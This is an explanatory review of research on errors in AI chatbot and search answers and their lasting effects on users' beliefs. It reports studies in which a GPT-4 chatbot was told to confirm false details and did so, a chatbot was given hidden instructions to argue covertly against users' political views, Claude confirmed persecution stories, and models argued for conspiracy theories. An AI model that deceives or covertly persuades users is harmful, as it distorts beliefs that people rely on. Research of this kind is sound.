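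Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell only from 89% to 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but from 64% to 40% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. About two thirds of the overall gap came from incomplete or unclear answers, although the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones. Someone who reads only the Spanish answer cannot tell what it leaves out that the English one includes.

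The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared on the loaded questions. The models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish, and they affirmed 1% and 2%, respectively. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample. An audit that tested only whether chatbots reject familiar election myths would have found the two languages nearly equal.

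The error rates probably overstate the problem for American voters in general, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also reached five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. They asked each question only once per model and language, which is enough to estimate an overall rate, but a chatbot that failed a question might have passed it on a second try.

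### One in ten AI Overviews

Google displays AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The New York Times commissioned the start-up Oumi to test them, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times article on the results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model, Gemini 3.

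The errors ranged from blatant to subtle. One user who had just seen a headline about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of it. An article about the death appeared directly below. Another overview stated that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, when it opened in 1986. Few readers would question that date, and a linked Wikipedia page gave both years.

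Even the correct answers were often hard to check. In February, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of them, up from 37% in October. Oumi says in its account of the work that the 91% accuracy figure covers only the fact asked for. An overview that gave the right year but a false detail in the next sentence would have counted as correct. The share of overviews containing some error could therefore be higher than 9%.

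Google rejected the study, saying it had "serious holes". According to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), the company objected that SimpleQA is full of errors, that the study used one AI to grade another, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for. Google also said that its Gemini models lead the industry in accuracy and that AI Overviews meet the same quality standard as its other search features.

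Google is right about the reference answers. Its own researchers, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), had already documented incorrect answers, uneven topic coverage and redundant questions in the original set when they built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. But 3 points would be a third of a 9% error rate, and a wrong reference answer usually makes a correct overview look wrong.

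The objection to AI grading also has some force, because even a small grading error matters when most answers are right. If *e* is the true error rate, *a* is the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that it marks right, then

measured error rate = *e*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *e*)*a*.

With a true error rate of 6%, a grader that rejects 4% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones would report

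0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.04 ≈ 9%.

Oumi had a person check a small sample of the grading. It used an OpenAI model to judge whether answers were correct, but published error rates only for HallOumi, its model for judging whether sources support a claim. Still, comparing a short answer with a reference is among the easier tasks for an AI grader, and SimpleQA Verified also relies on one.

The unrealistic questions are a more serious problem. Ortiz explains that OpenAI's trainers had to write questions that an older OpenAI model got wrong and that have a single indisputable answer that never changes. Ordinary searches are often easier, which would make 9% too high. But they also include health questions and breaking news, where the answer may be disputed or out of date, so the real rate could be higher on the searches that matter most. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called this objection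 "somewhat valid" but defended testing the product through its public page, since Google offers researchers no better access. Google could largely settle the dispute by letting outsiders grade a random sample of real searches.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, came closer to real use by entering 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The sources contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Oumi had found about a third of claims unsupported. A lower figure is unsurprising because the questions differed and Xu and colleagues checked claims against the whole page, while Oumi used only the passages Google had linked to. Neither figure is an error rate, since a claim can be true even if the cited page does not mention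 it.

### Looking for one subtle fault

An audit can also look for a single fault that general accuracy grades tend to miss. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of AI Overviews contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor, as did 7% of featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google also puts at the top of its results. Some questions, such as those about nappy sizes, need no medical warning, so the 89% of overviews without a safeguard were not necessarily all faulty. To calculate a fault rate, someone would have to decide which answers needed one.

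*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) deals with this by giving the grader a separate list of criteria for each question. It used 3,611 health questions for which physicians had already listed what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 checked the AI Overviews against those lists. For the honey question, such a list could include the warning about pacifiers, and an answer that omitted the warning would lose marks even if it was entirely true.

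Peters and Chin-Yee checked AI summaries of scientific papers for exaggeration and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of them. Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 80 middle-aged men, and an AI summarizes this as "the drug reduces pain." The summary extends the result to women, older people and everyone else outside the trial. A grader can find this error by comparing the summary with the paper, without knowing whether the drug works for other people. Someone who reads only the summary can't make that comparison.

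### Records of real conversations

Auditors invent or select their questions, but AI companies have records of what users really asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used privacy-preserving software to rate conversations for three risks: that the user would form distorted beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. The software also grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could describe patterns without publishing anyone's chat.

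Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others, so a company that relied on user ratings to find harmful answers would tend to miss these conversations.

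The low rate is weak evidence about subtle errors because the ratings had no answer key like the one election officials' websites provided for the voting audit. If Claude told a parent that honey is safe from six months and the parent replied with thanks, the conversation would look successful to any classifier that did not know the right age.

The researchers rated the *potential* for distortion because they usually could not observe what users went on to believe or do. A few conversations did contain evidence, as when users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude wrote for them. Otherwise, the transcripts do not show what happened after the chat, such as whether the parent bought honey or read the warning on the jar. For privacy reasons, the researchers also looked at each transcript separately, so they could not follow one person's beliefs across conversations.

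### From an error rate to an estimate of harm

Audits measure how often faulty answers appear. The Times article went further and multiplied Oumi's rate by Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, which gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour:

5 trillion / 8,760 hours × 9% ≈ 51 million.

But Google does not show an AI Overview for every search. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their searches, and at that rate the total would be about 7 million an hour. This is still a rough guess, because they used trending searches, which differ from other searches. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The 9% error rate also comes from trivia questions that each count once, whereas on Google one popular question may account for millions of searches. A better estimate would need separate error rates for different kinds of search, each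 weighted by how often people see the answers.

The result would still be a number of wrong answers, and estimating harm from it requires the later steps in the chain from error to harm. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of the people shown 7 million wrong overviews an hour read the faulty sentence, 80% of those believe it, 5% of the believers act on it, and 1% of those suffer a serious loss. There would then be 1,400 serious losses an hour. If each of the four shares were half as large, there would be about 88. The laboratory experiments provide some evidence about belief and action, but their participants knew they were in a study and saw far more errors than Google's users do.

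The estimate also needs a comparison with users who don't see AI Overviews. Some of the people misled by an overview would have found the same error on a web page, and others would have clicked on a page with the correct answer. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. That makes users less likely to discover a mistake. Researchers could measure harm more directly with the same design by randomly hiding the overviews from some users, then asking all users what they believed about the topics they had searched for.

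## Following people's beliefs over weeks and months

A survey taken right after a search can show who believes a wrong answer, but not who will still believe it a month later. Suppose 100 parents accept a chatbot's claim that babies can eat honey from six months. After a month, some have forgotten the number, others have read the correct age on a jar, and the rest still believe the chatbot. A few may have relied on the error in later decisions, for example by ignoring a nurse who gave the correct age. A single survey after a month would also be incomplete, because it would miss parents who gave a baby honey before learning the correct age. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to find out how much harm the error did.

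Most experiments on wrong answers end within a single session. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, recorded whether people accepted an AI's wrong answers when they saw them. A long-horizon evaluation instead measures effects on beliefs or knowledge weeks, months or years after exposure. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments on memory and on political views.

### False memories

People can come to remember things that never happened because someone mentioned them in a question. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has studied this for decades, mostly with eyewitnesses, and worked with researchers at MIT on two experiments with chatbots.

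In the more recent experiment, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it, some discussed it with a chatbot, and the rest did neither. The summary and the chatbot each came in an honest version and a version with subtle falsehoods. The misleading summary gave people more false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot gave them significantly more still. Discussing the article with the chatbot therefore seems to have made the falsehoods more memorable than reading them in a summary did. But each condition had only about 36 people, and the researchers had set up the chatbot to mislead, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes errors by accident.

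The earlier experiment, described in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), followed people for a week. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. A control group then took a memory test without being questioned first. The other three groups first answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which assumed something false, such as that the robbers had come by car. One group answered on a written form, and another answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. The third group's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, also commented on the answers and was instructed to confirm the false details. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

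In the memory test, participants rated each detail from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). An answer above 4 on one of the five false details counted as a false memory. All but six people repeated the test a week later:

| Questioning | False memories at once | After one week | Excess over control at once | Excess after one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
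| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. The chatbot's effect, measured as the difference from the control group, shrank by about a third over the week. False memories in the GPT-4 chatbot group did not decline, as Chan and colleagues emphasize, but those in the control group nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused some of this increase, because its questions introduced the false details to people who had never heard of them. With about 50 people per group, some of the change could also be due to chance.

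The scripted chatbot did not do significantly more harm than the written form, which suggests that the harm came less from the chat format than from GPT-4's tendency to confirm a false detail and elaborate on it.

Confidence in the false memories also stayed higher with the GPT-4 chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 3, it averaged 1.02 immediately and 1.12 after a week, compared with 0.48 and 0.68 in the control group. These averages are hard to interpret. Every false memory scored at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros for people who had none. The average can therefore rise because more people have false memories, even if nobody is more confident in them.

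The experiment shows that people can still believe a false detail from a chatbot a week later. The experiment is close to a worst case, because the chatbot confirmed the detail right after introducing it. A parent who reads "six months" once, in an answer about something else, gets no such reinforcement.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A common worry about chatbots is that slight influences add up over months of use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this for political opinions. They built their own chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

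For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The other 632 also used it without them for eight weeks, then had one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

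| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, apparently mainly because they seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave everyone economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. When the subject came up, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

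The rarity of covert arguments does not fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that people who received at least one covert argument shifted by 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings received 1.87 covert arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. Seven weekly surveys also showed no growth in the effect. These results count against the idea that brief mentions steadily add up to a large change of opinion, at least over eight weeks.

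People answered the survey minutes after the open conversation but days or weeks after most of the covert arguments, which weakens the comparison between the 1-point covert effect and the 21-point open effect. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey people again four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 21-point effect lasted, but they dropped that survey because the covert effect was so small.

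### How fast an effect fades

A pilot with the same chatbot service did follow an effect as it faded. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of the chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave both sides. The researchers removed these instructions at the end of July and kept asking about the subject until the final survey:

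| Weeks since first survey | Shift towards the favorable view, five questions | Drop in agreement that scientists consider social media harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and neither figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. A researcher who had surveyed people only at nine weeks might have concluded that the conversation had no effect. But the shift on the five questions averaged about 0.09 over the nine weeks, more than three times its final value.

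The last column is relevant to false balance because a one-sided conversation changed people's beliefs about the state of scientific opinion, and the change was still detectable eight weeks later. But the result comes from one of five questions in a pilot that Velez and colleagues did not preregister. The scientific evidence about social media is also mixed, so people who became less sure that scientists agree were not necessarily misled.

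### Why persuasion does not settle the question of errors

An accidental factual error may shift a user's belief much more than a covert argument does. A parent who asks about honey and gets a wrong answer is paying attention and probably has no opinion to defend. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot had to wait for an opening in the conversation, and it argued against a position participants already held.

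However, covert arguments all push a person in one direction on one subject, while accidental errors are scattered. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. If 5% of those contained a subtle error, each person would have seen about three, probably on three different subjects. The group's average opinion on any one subject would hardly change, but each person would have up to three new false beliefs, and a survey about basic income would detect none of them.

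Users may also become suspicious of persuasion because of its political slant, which an error such as a wrong age for honey does not have. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a chatbot's hidden instructions have a small effect on opinions when the chatbot acts on them only in occasional remarks, but little evidence about how many false beliefs people pick up from answers to their own questions.

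### Chatbots compared with web search

The main evidence that chatbots do not misinform people on balance comes from Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports their randomized trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again.

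In the main trial, 1,147 people used either a search engine or one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral. Researching the statements made people believe the true ones more and the false ones less, about equally with chatbots and search. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users. In a further trial, instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade participants made no detectable difference to these results.

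Unlike experiments with planted errors, these trials counted the benefit of right answers as well as the damage from wrong ones. Participants also chose their own questions and received the chatbots' unaltered answers, so any errors were the chatbots' own.

However, the trials don't quite establish that chatbots and search are equally good. On the scale of the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. They count it in favor of equivalence that their interval contains this whole range, but the usual rule requires the interval to fit inside the range. The data are compatible with chatbots producing anywhere from about a third less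 learning than search to 50% more.

The 16 statements also limit what the trials could detect. They covered prominent political issues, on which models have plenty of training text. The survey would have missed any wrong figure a chatbot gave that was not among the statements. Participants rated the statements right after their research, so the trials could not show whether knowledge from a chatbot lasts as long as knowledge from a search. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

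Other studies of learning from chatbots differ in whether they measure knowledge or only people's sense of it. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people tried a chatbot that gives voting advice and then rated how much more they understood about politics, with a median of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Such a rating cannot detect subtle errors, because a person who has just learned something false can also feel better informed. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examines changes in political knowledge and in people's confidence in their understanding separately, so it can show when confidence rises without knowledge.

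According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI about subjects such as housing and immigration made people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days. A survey that asked only which side people were on could miss this loss of confidence.

### Designing a long-horizon evaluation

None of these studies measured whether ordinary chatbot use leaves people with more false beliefs after several months. Parents of newborns would be good participants for such a study, because they look up many of the same things at about the same time. Researchers could compile 60 common questions on infant care, with answers from official guidance, and follow parents for six months.

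The main outcome would be the share of questions parents answer correctly. "I don't know" should be a separate response, because parents who choose it can still ask someone, while those with a wrong answer may see no need to. Parents would also state how sure they are of each answer. The researchers could then calculate a Brier score for each parent, as they would for a model, and see whether chatbot users become overconfident.

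Parents may overstate how often they check answers. With their consent, researchers could instead record how often parents open a second source before they stop searching. At the end of the study, every parent could judge the same mixture of right and wrong answers, which would show whether months of chatbot use had changed how well they notice errors.

Asking people the same questions repeatedly can change their beliefs, as may have happened in Chan and colleagues' control group. For example, a parent who is asked about honey may look up the answer. To limit this, each survey could give each parent a random 20 of the 60 questions. Some parents could also take only the last survey. If they scored the same as the others, the earlier surveys probably had little effect.

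### Who gets the chatbot, and when

The comparison condition could be a search engine, but the researchers would have to hide its AI summaries or accept that they are comparing two kinds of AI. Luettgau and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own trials. A comparison with whatever parents normally do would be more realistic, but the result would change as more parents adopted chatbots.

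Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Without it, parents who choose a chatbot might be younger or more hurried than those who don't, and their beliefs would differ anyway. Some parents will ignore their assignment, but the researchers should still analyze them in their original groups, because those who switch are not a random selection. Analyzing them this way makes the measured effect smaller.

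A hospital or company that plans to give everyone the chatbot can introduce it in stages. For example, it could put 12 clinics in random order and add two a month. Clinics still waiting serve as the comparison for those that already have the chatbot, and nobody has to go without it permanently. But the comparison disappears once the last clinics join, so this schedule could not reveal an effect that takes a year to develop. The analysis also has to allow for changes over time that affect all the clinics, such as a news story about infant botulism.

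The first surveys should be close together, because about 40% of the effect in the social media pilot disappeared within three weeks. A reasonable schedule would be to survey people before they get access to the chatbot, then at one week, three weeks, three months and six months. The researchers also need to save the chatbot's answers with their dates, because the developer may replace the model during the study, and an average over two models may not describe either one accurately.

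### Dropout and spread

People leave long studies, and a small difference between groups in who leaves can bias the result by more than the effect being measured. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey. Equal rates are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of people left. Suppose 19% of parents leave each group, and those who leave the chatbot group would have scored 10 points lower than those who leave the search group because they know less. The survey would then overstate the chatbot group's relative score by 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 points, enough to hide a real loss of 1 point. The researchers can compare the baseline scores of those who leave each group, pay people to answer the last survey, and report how different the missing parents would have to be to overturn the result.

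Errors can also spread to people in the comparison group, for instance when parents post them online. People in both groups then hold the same false belief, so the difference between the groups understates the harm. Researchers can reduce this spread by assigning whole clinics or towns to each group instead of individuals. They can also ask parents where they learned each answer, or survey a few relatives who are not in the study. Errors that enter shared sources, such as reference works, reach everyone, so they will not show up in this kind of comparison.

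### Planting errors and correcting them

Errors planted in a long study have to be harmless, such as a wrong opening year for a museum, because researchers can't leave parents believing for six months that honey is safe for babies. People may forget a museum's opening year sooner than advice about their own child.

Consent is also a problem, because a warning about false information could make people check more than they usually do. Velez and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, and acknowledge that people knew they were in a study. Researchers who mention the false information only in general terms have to explain everything afterwards, as Luettgau and colleagues did in their trials.

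Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models raised belief when they argued for a theory, and later corrections reversed the increase. But people whose AI had argued for a theory also reported more trust in AI than people whose AI had argued against it. Researchers who plant errors should therefore check that a correction has returned both belief and trust to their earlier levels, and check again some weeks later. They also cannot correct the error for friends a participant has passed it on to.

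Studying the errors a chatbot already makes is safer. The researchers could give half the parents the standard product and the other half a version with better-hedged or fact-checked answers. Nobody would get worse information than an ordinary user, and the difference between the groups would measure the harm the improvements prevent. If the researchers notice a dangerous answer, they still have to warn the parent at once. They can record what the parent believes just before the warning, so that the worst cases are still counted in the results.

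### How many people it takes

The effect on any one belief is likely to be small. Suppose that a quarter of parents ask the chatbot about a given subject, that 5% of them get a wrong answer, and that 80% of those believe it. If all of them would otherwise have known the right answer, the share of parents who are wrong rises by

0.25 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 1 percentage point.

Among a million parents, that is 10,000 people. To detect a difference of *δ* points between two equal groups, each group needs about

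*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome in points. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one, known as 80% power. For a yes/no belief that half of people hold, *σ* is 50, so a 1-point difference requires

2 × 7.84 × 2,500 / 1 = 39,200 people per group.

The number falls with the square of the effect, so a 5-point difference requires only about 1,570. A survey before the study also helps, because it accounts for much of the variation between people. If the earlier answers have a correlation of *r* with the later ones, the researchers can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*²:

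| Difference to detect | No earlier survey | Earlier survey, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 14,100 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 560 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a single yes/no question but plausible for a score over many questions. Such a score also varies less between people than a single answer does. If parents' scores on 20 questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 6,300 people per group without an earlier survey and 2,300 with one. But an average can hide a dangerous error about honey among 19 harmless answers.

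Other features of the study push the numbers up. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received a covert argument by only 51 percentage points. If a chatbot study had the same problem, a 1-point effect on those who used the chatbot would appear as about half a point, and the 14,100 would become about 54,000. Assigning whole clinics also costs precision, because people at one clinic tend to resemble each other. With *m* people per clinic and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the researchers have to multiply the sample by

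1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

For 50 people per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02, this is 1.98, so the sample nearly doubles.

Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 1 point with a standard error of 1.36 points, so an effect on that question had to be about 3.8 points for their experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They invited 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 14,100 would take about 44 million invitations. A developer could assemble groups of this size much more easily by randomizing its existing users, provided that it let outside researchers choose the questions and publish the answers.

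## Models and measurements of shared knowledge

Randomized trials miss errors that reach everyone, so researchers study effects on a whole society with mathematical models and by tracking public sources such as Wikipedia. Wachter and colleagues expect subtle errors to degrade knowledge as they accumulate, but whether the errors accumulate depends on how fast people remove them.

### How one error becomes many

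Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong age at which babies can eat honey, and a parenting blog repeats it. Other writers copy the blog, an editor cites one of their articles in a reference work, and developers collect all these pages as training text for the next model. But a chatbot with web search can find the blog and repeat the error within days.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that models' answers became less varied when the models retrieved their own earlier output. The paper warns that articles written by people could have the same effect. For example, a writer might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and base an article on the list. The article's substance would be the model's answer, but software that detects AI-written text would not flag it because a person wrote every word.

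A popular chatbot can also give the same error to many people. Suppose five friends each get advice that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they ask five different nurses whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that most of the friends get wrong advice is about 0.9%. If they all get the same answer from the same chatbot, that chance is 10%, and comparing answers will reassure them even when the answer is wrong.

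Finally, fewer people may be able to correct the error. A nurse who knows why honey is dangerous can immediately reject "six months", but someone who has only looked up the number cannot.

### An illustration of how errors accumulate

The following model is a simple illustration, not a published result. Let *E* be the share of claims in shared text that are wrong. In each period, AI-written text replaces a share *s* of the text. The new text inherits the existing errors and adds new ones at a rate *m*, and people then correct a share *c* of all its errors:

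next *E* = (1 − *s*)*E* + *s*(1 − *c*)(*E* + *m*).

*E* stops changing when the new text contains the same share of errors as the text it replaces, which happens at

*E* = *m*(1 − *c*) / *c*.

If 2% of claims are wrong at the start, the AI adds errors at a rate of 2%, and it replaces 10% of the text per period, the results are:

| Share of errors corrected | After 10 periods | After 50 periods | In the long run |
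|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 18% |

The formula for the long-run error share does not include *s*, the volume of AI text. If AI replaced 20% of the text per period, the error share would approach the same 18% about twice as fast. The long-run share depends on how many errors the AI adds and how many people correct, and people can correct only errors they detect. An AI that made half as many new errors would not help if people also corrected half as many, since the long-run share is 19% with *m* at 1% and *c* at 5%.

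The numbers are rough because the formula counts a new error even if it falls on a claim that was already wrong. Allowing for this overlap reduces the 18% to about 15%.

More importantly, all new text in the model comes from AI. Suppose a fifth of it came from people who had checked the facts themselves and got 2% wrong. With a tenth of the AI's errors corrected, this would lower the long-run share of errors from 18% to about 7%. The volume of AI text therefore does affect the long-run share if it displaces independent research. The model also treats all errors as equally serious and all pages as equally well read, and it leaves out AI systems that correct errors.

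### Models trained on their own output

Early work on feedback loops studied AI models, not people. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text produced by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the output barely resembled the original data. They called this "model collapse". *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, in which a small model continued a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the output was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

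Later work made collapse look less inevitable. Peterson cites research in which adding human-made data preserved the original variety under some conditions, although in another study, small amounts of AI-generated data damaged an image model, which then recovered only with difficulty. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) notes that training a model on another model's output can improve it, though repeated rounds tend to narrow what it learns. The early experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when each model learns mainly from the previous one, but poor evidence about products whose developers choose their training data.

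### Knowledge collapse

Peterson asked whether something similar could happen to people. In his model, knowledge is a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Over 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to learn from the full distribution, to learn more cheaply from an AI that leaves out the edges, or not to learn at all. The 100 most recent samples form the public's picture of the world. People earn more if their sample brings this picture closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable when others neglect it. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the existing public picture covers everything there is to know.

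Peterson measured the distance between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when learning from the AI cost as much as learning from the full distribution, 0.22 when it cost 20% less, and 0.40 when it cost half as much.

These results depend on a very narrow AI, which never returned anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average. That limit would exclude about 45% of a normal distribution. When Peterson moved it to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Without new generations, public knowledge still lost the extremes of the distribution, but the loss did not grow over time. People who quickly learned which source was more valuable also offset some of the loss.

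The AI in this model supplies only true information, so the model describes harm from omissions rather than from wrong answers. Peterson found a real omission of this kind by asking two small AI models to list 20 languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian.

### Lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how a shared belief could become fixed even though people keep seeing new evidence. In their model, many people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes a new, imperfect observation every round and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone.

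The trouble is double counting. Suppose a parent thinks honey is safe at six months and tells the chatbot, whose developer trains the next version on such conversations. When the chatbot repeats the claim, the parent takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the AI learns from that confidence in turn. Observations add the same amount of evidence each round, while double counting multiplies the apparent evidence and eventually swamps them. This happens if

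(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1,

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ<sub>1</sub> is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which may make the result less alarming for a chatbot with a billion users than it sounds. The proof shows that the group does not settle on the truth, but not how far off it ends up. If thousands of people make good observations before the belief becomes fixed, the error could be tiny. The model also leaves out fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, both of which work against lock-in.

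The researchers then simulated 100 people and an authority with the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people debated four questions from an online forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, they converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the same model simulated everyone and no new evidence arrived, so some convergence was to be expected.

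*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast an AI should learn from the people it influences. In the model, everyone makes one observation at the start and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of their contacts and the AI. If the AI updates slowly, its developers can weight people's beliefs in a way that brings the group closer to the truth across a range of social networks. If it updates too fast, no weighting does this reliably, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs it has just shaped. Using several local systems, each trained on people who know a particular subject, improved learning in every case the researchers considered. Replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one subject. The model leaves out any observations people make later, such as reading a warning label.

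### When people stop learning

Accurate AI answers could also damage shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work out their own case also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution online. If an AI solves the particular case, people make less effort and contribute less. General knowledge then goes out of date faster than people renew it, and at worst disappears.

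In this model, a more accurate AI can leave society worse off because people make less effort. General knowledge collapses only if effort falls sharply when people have less reason to make it. With the paper's cost function, general knowledge can die out from a low level only if doubling one's effort raises the cost of a further unit of effort by less than about 19%. If the cost rises by more, even a small stock of knowledge recovers.

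The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. This seems too strong for many everyday questions, since a parent can follow the advice to wait until 12 months before giving a baby honey without knowing anything about botulism. The researchers relaxed a different assumption by letting AI generate some general knowledge itself. In that version, knowledge could still fall to a low level, but not to zero. Better ways of pooling what people learn always helped.

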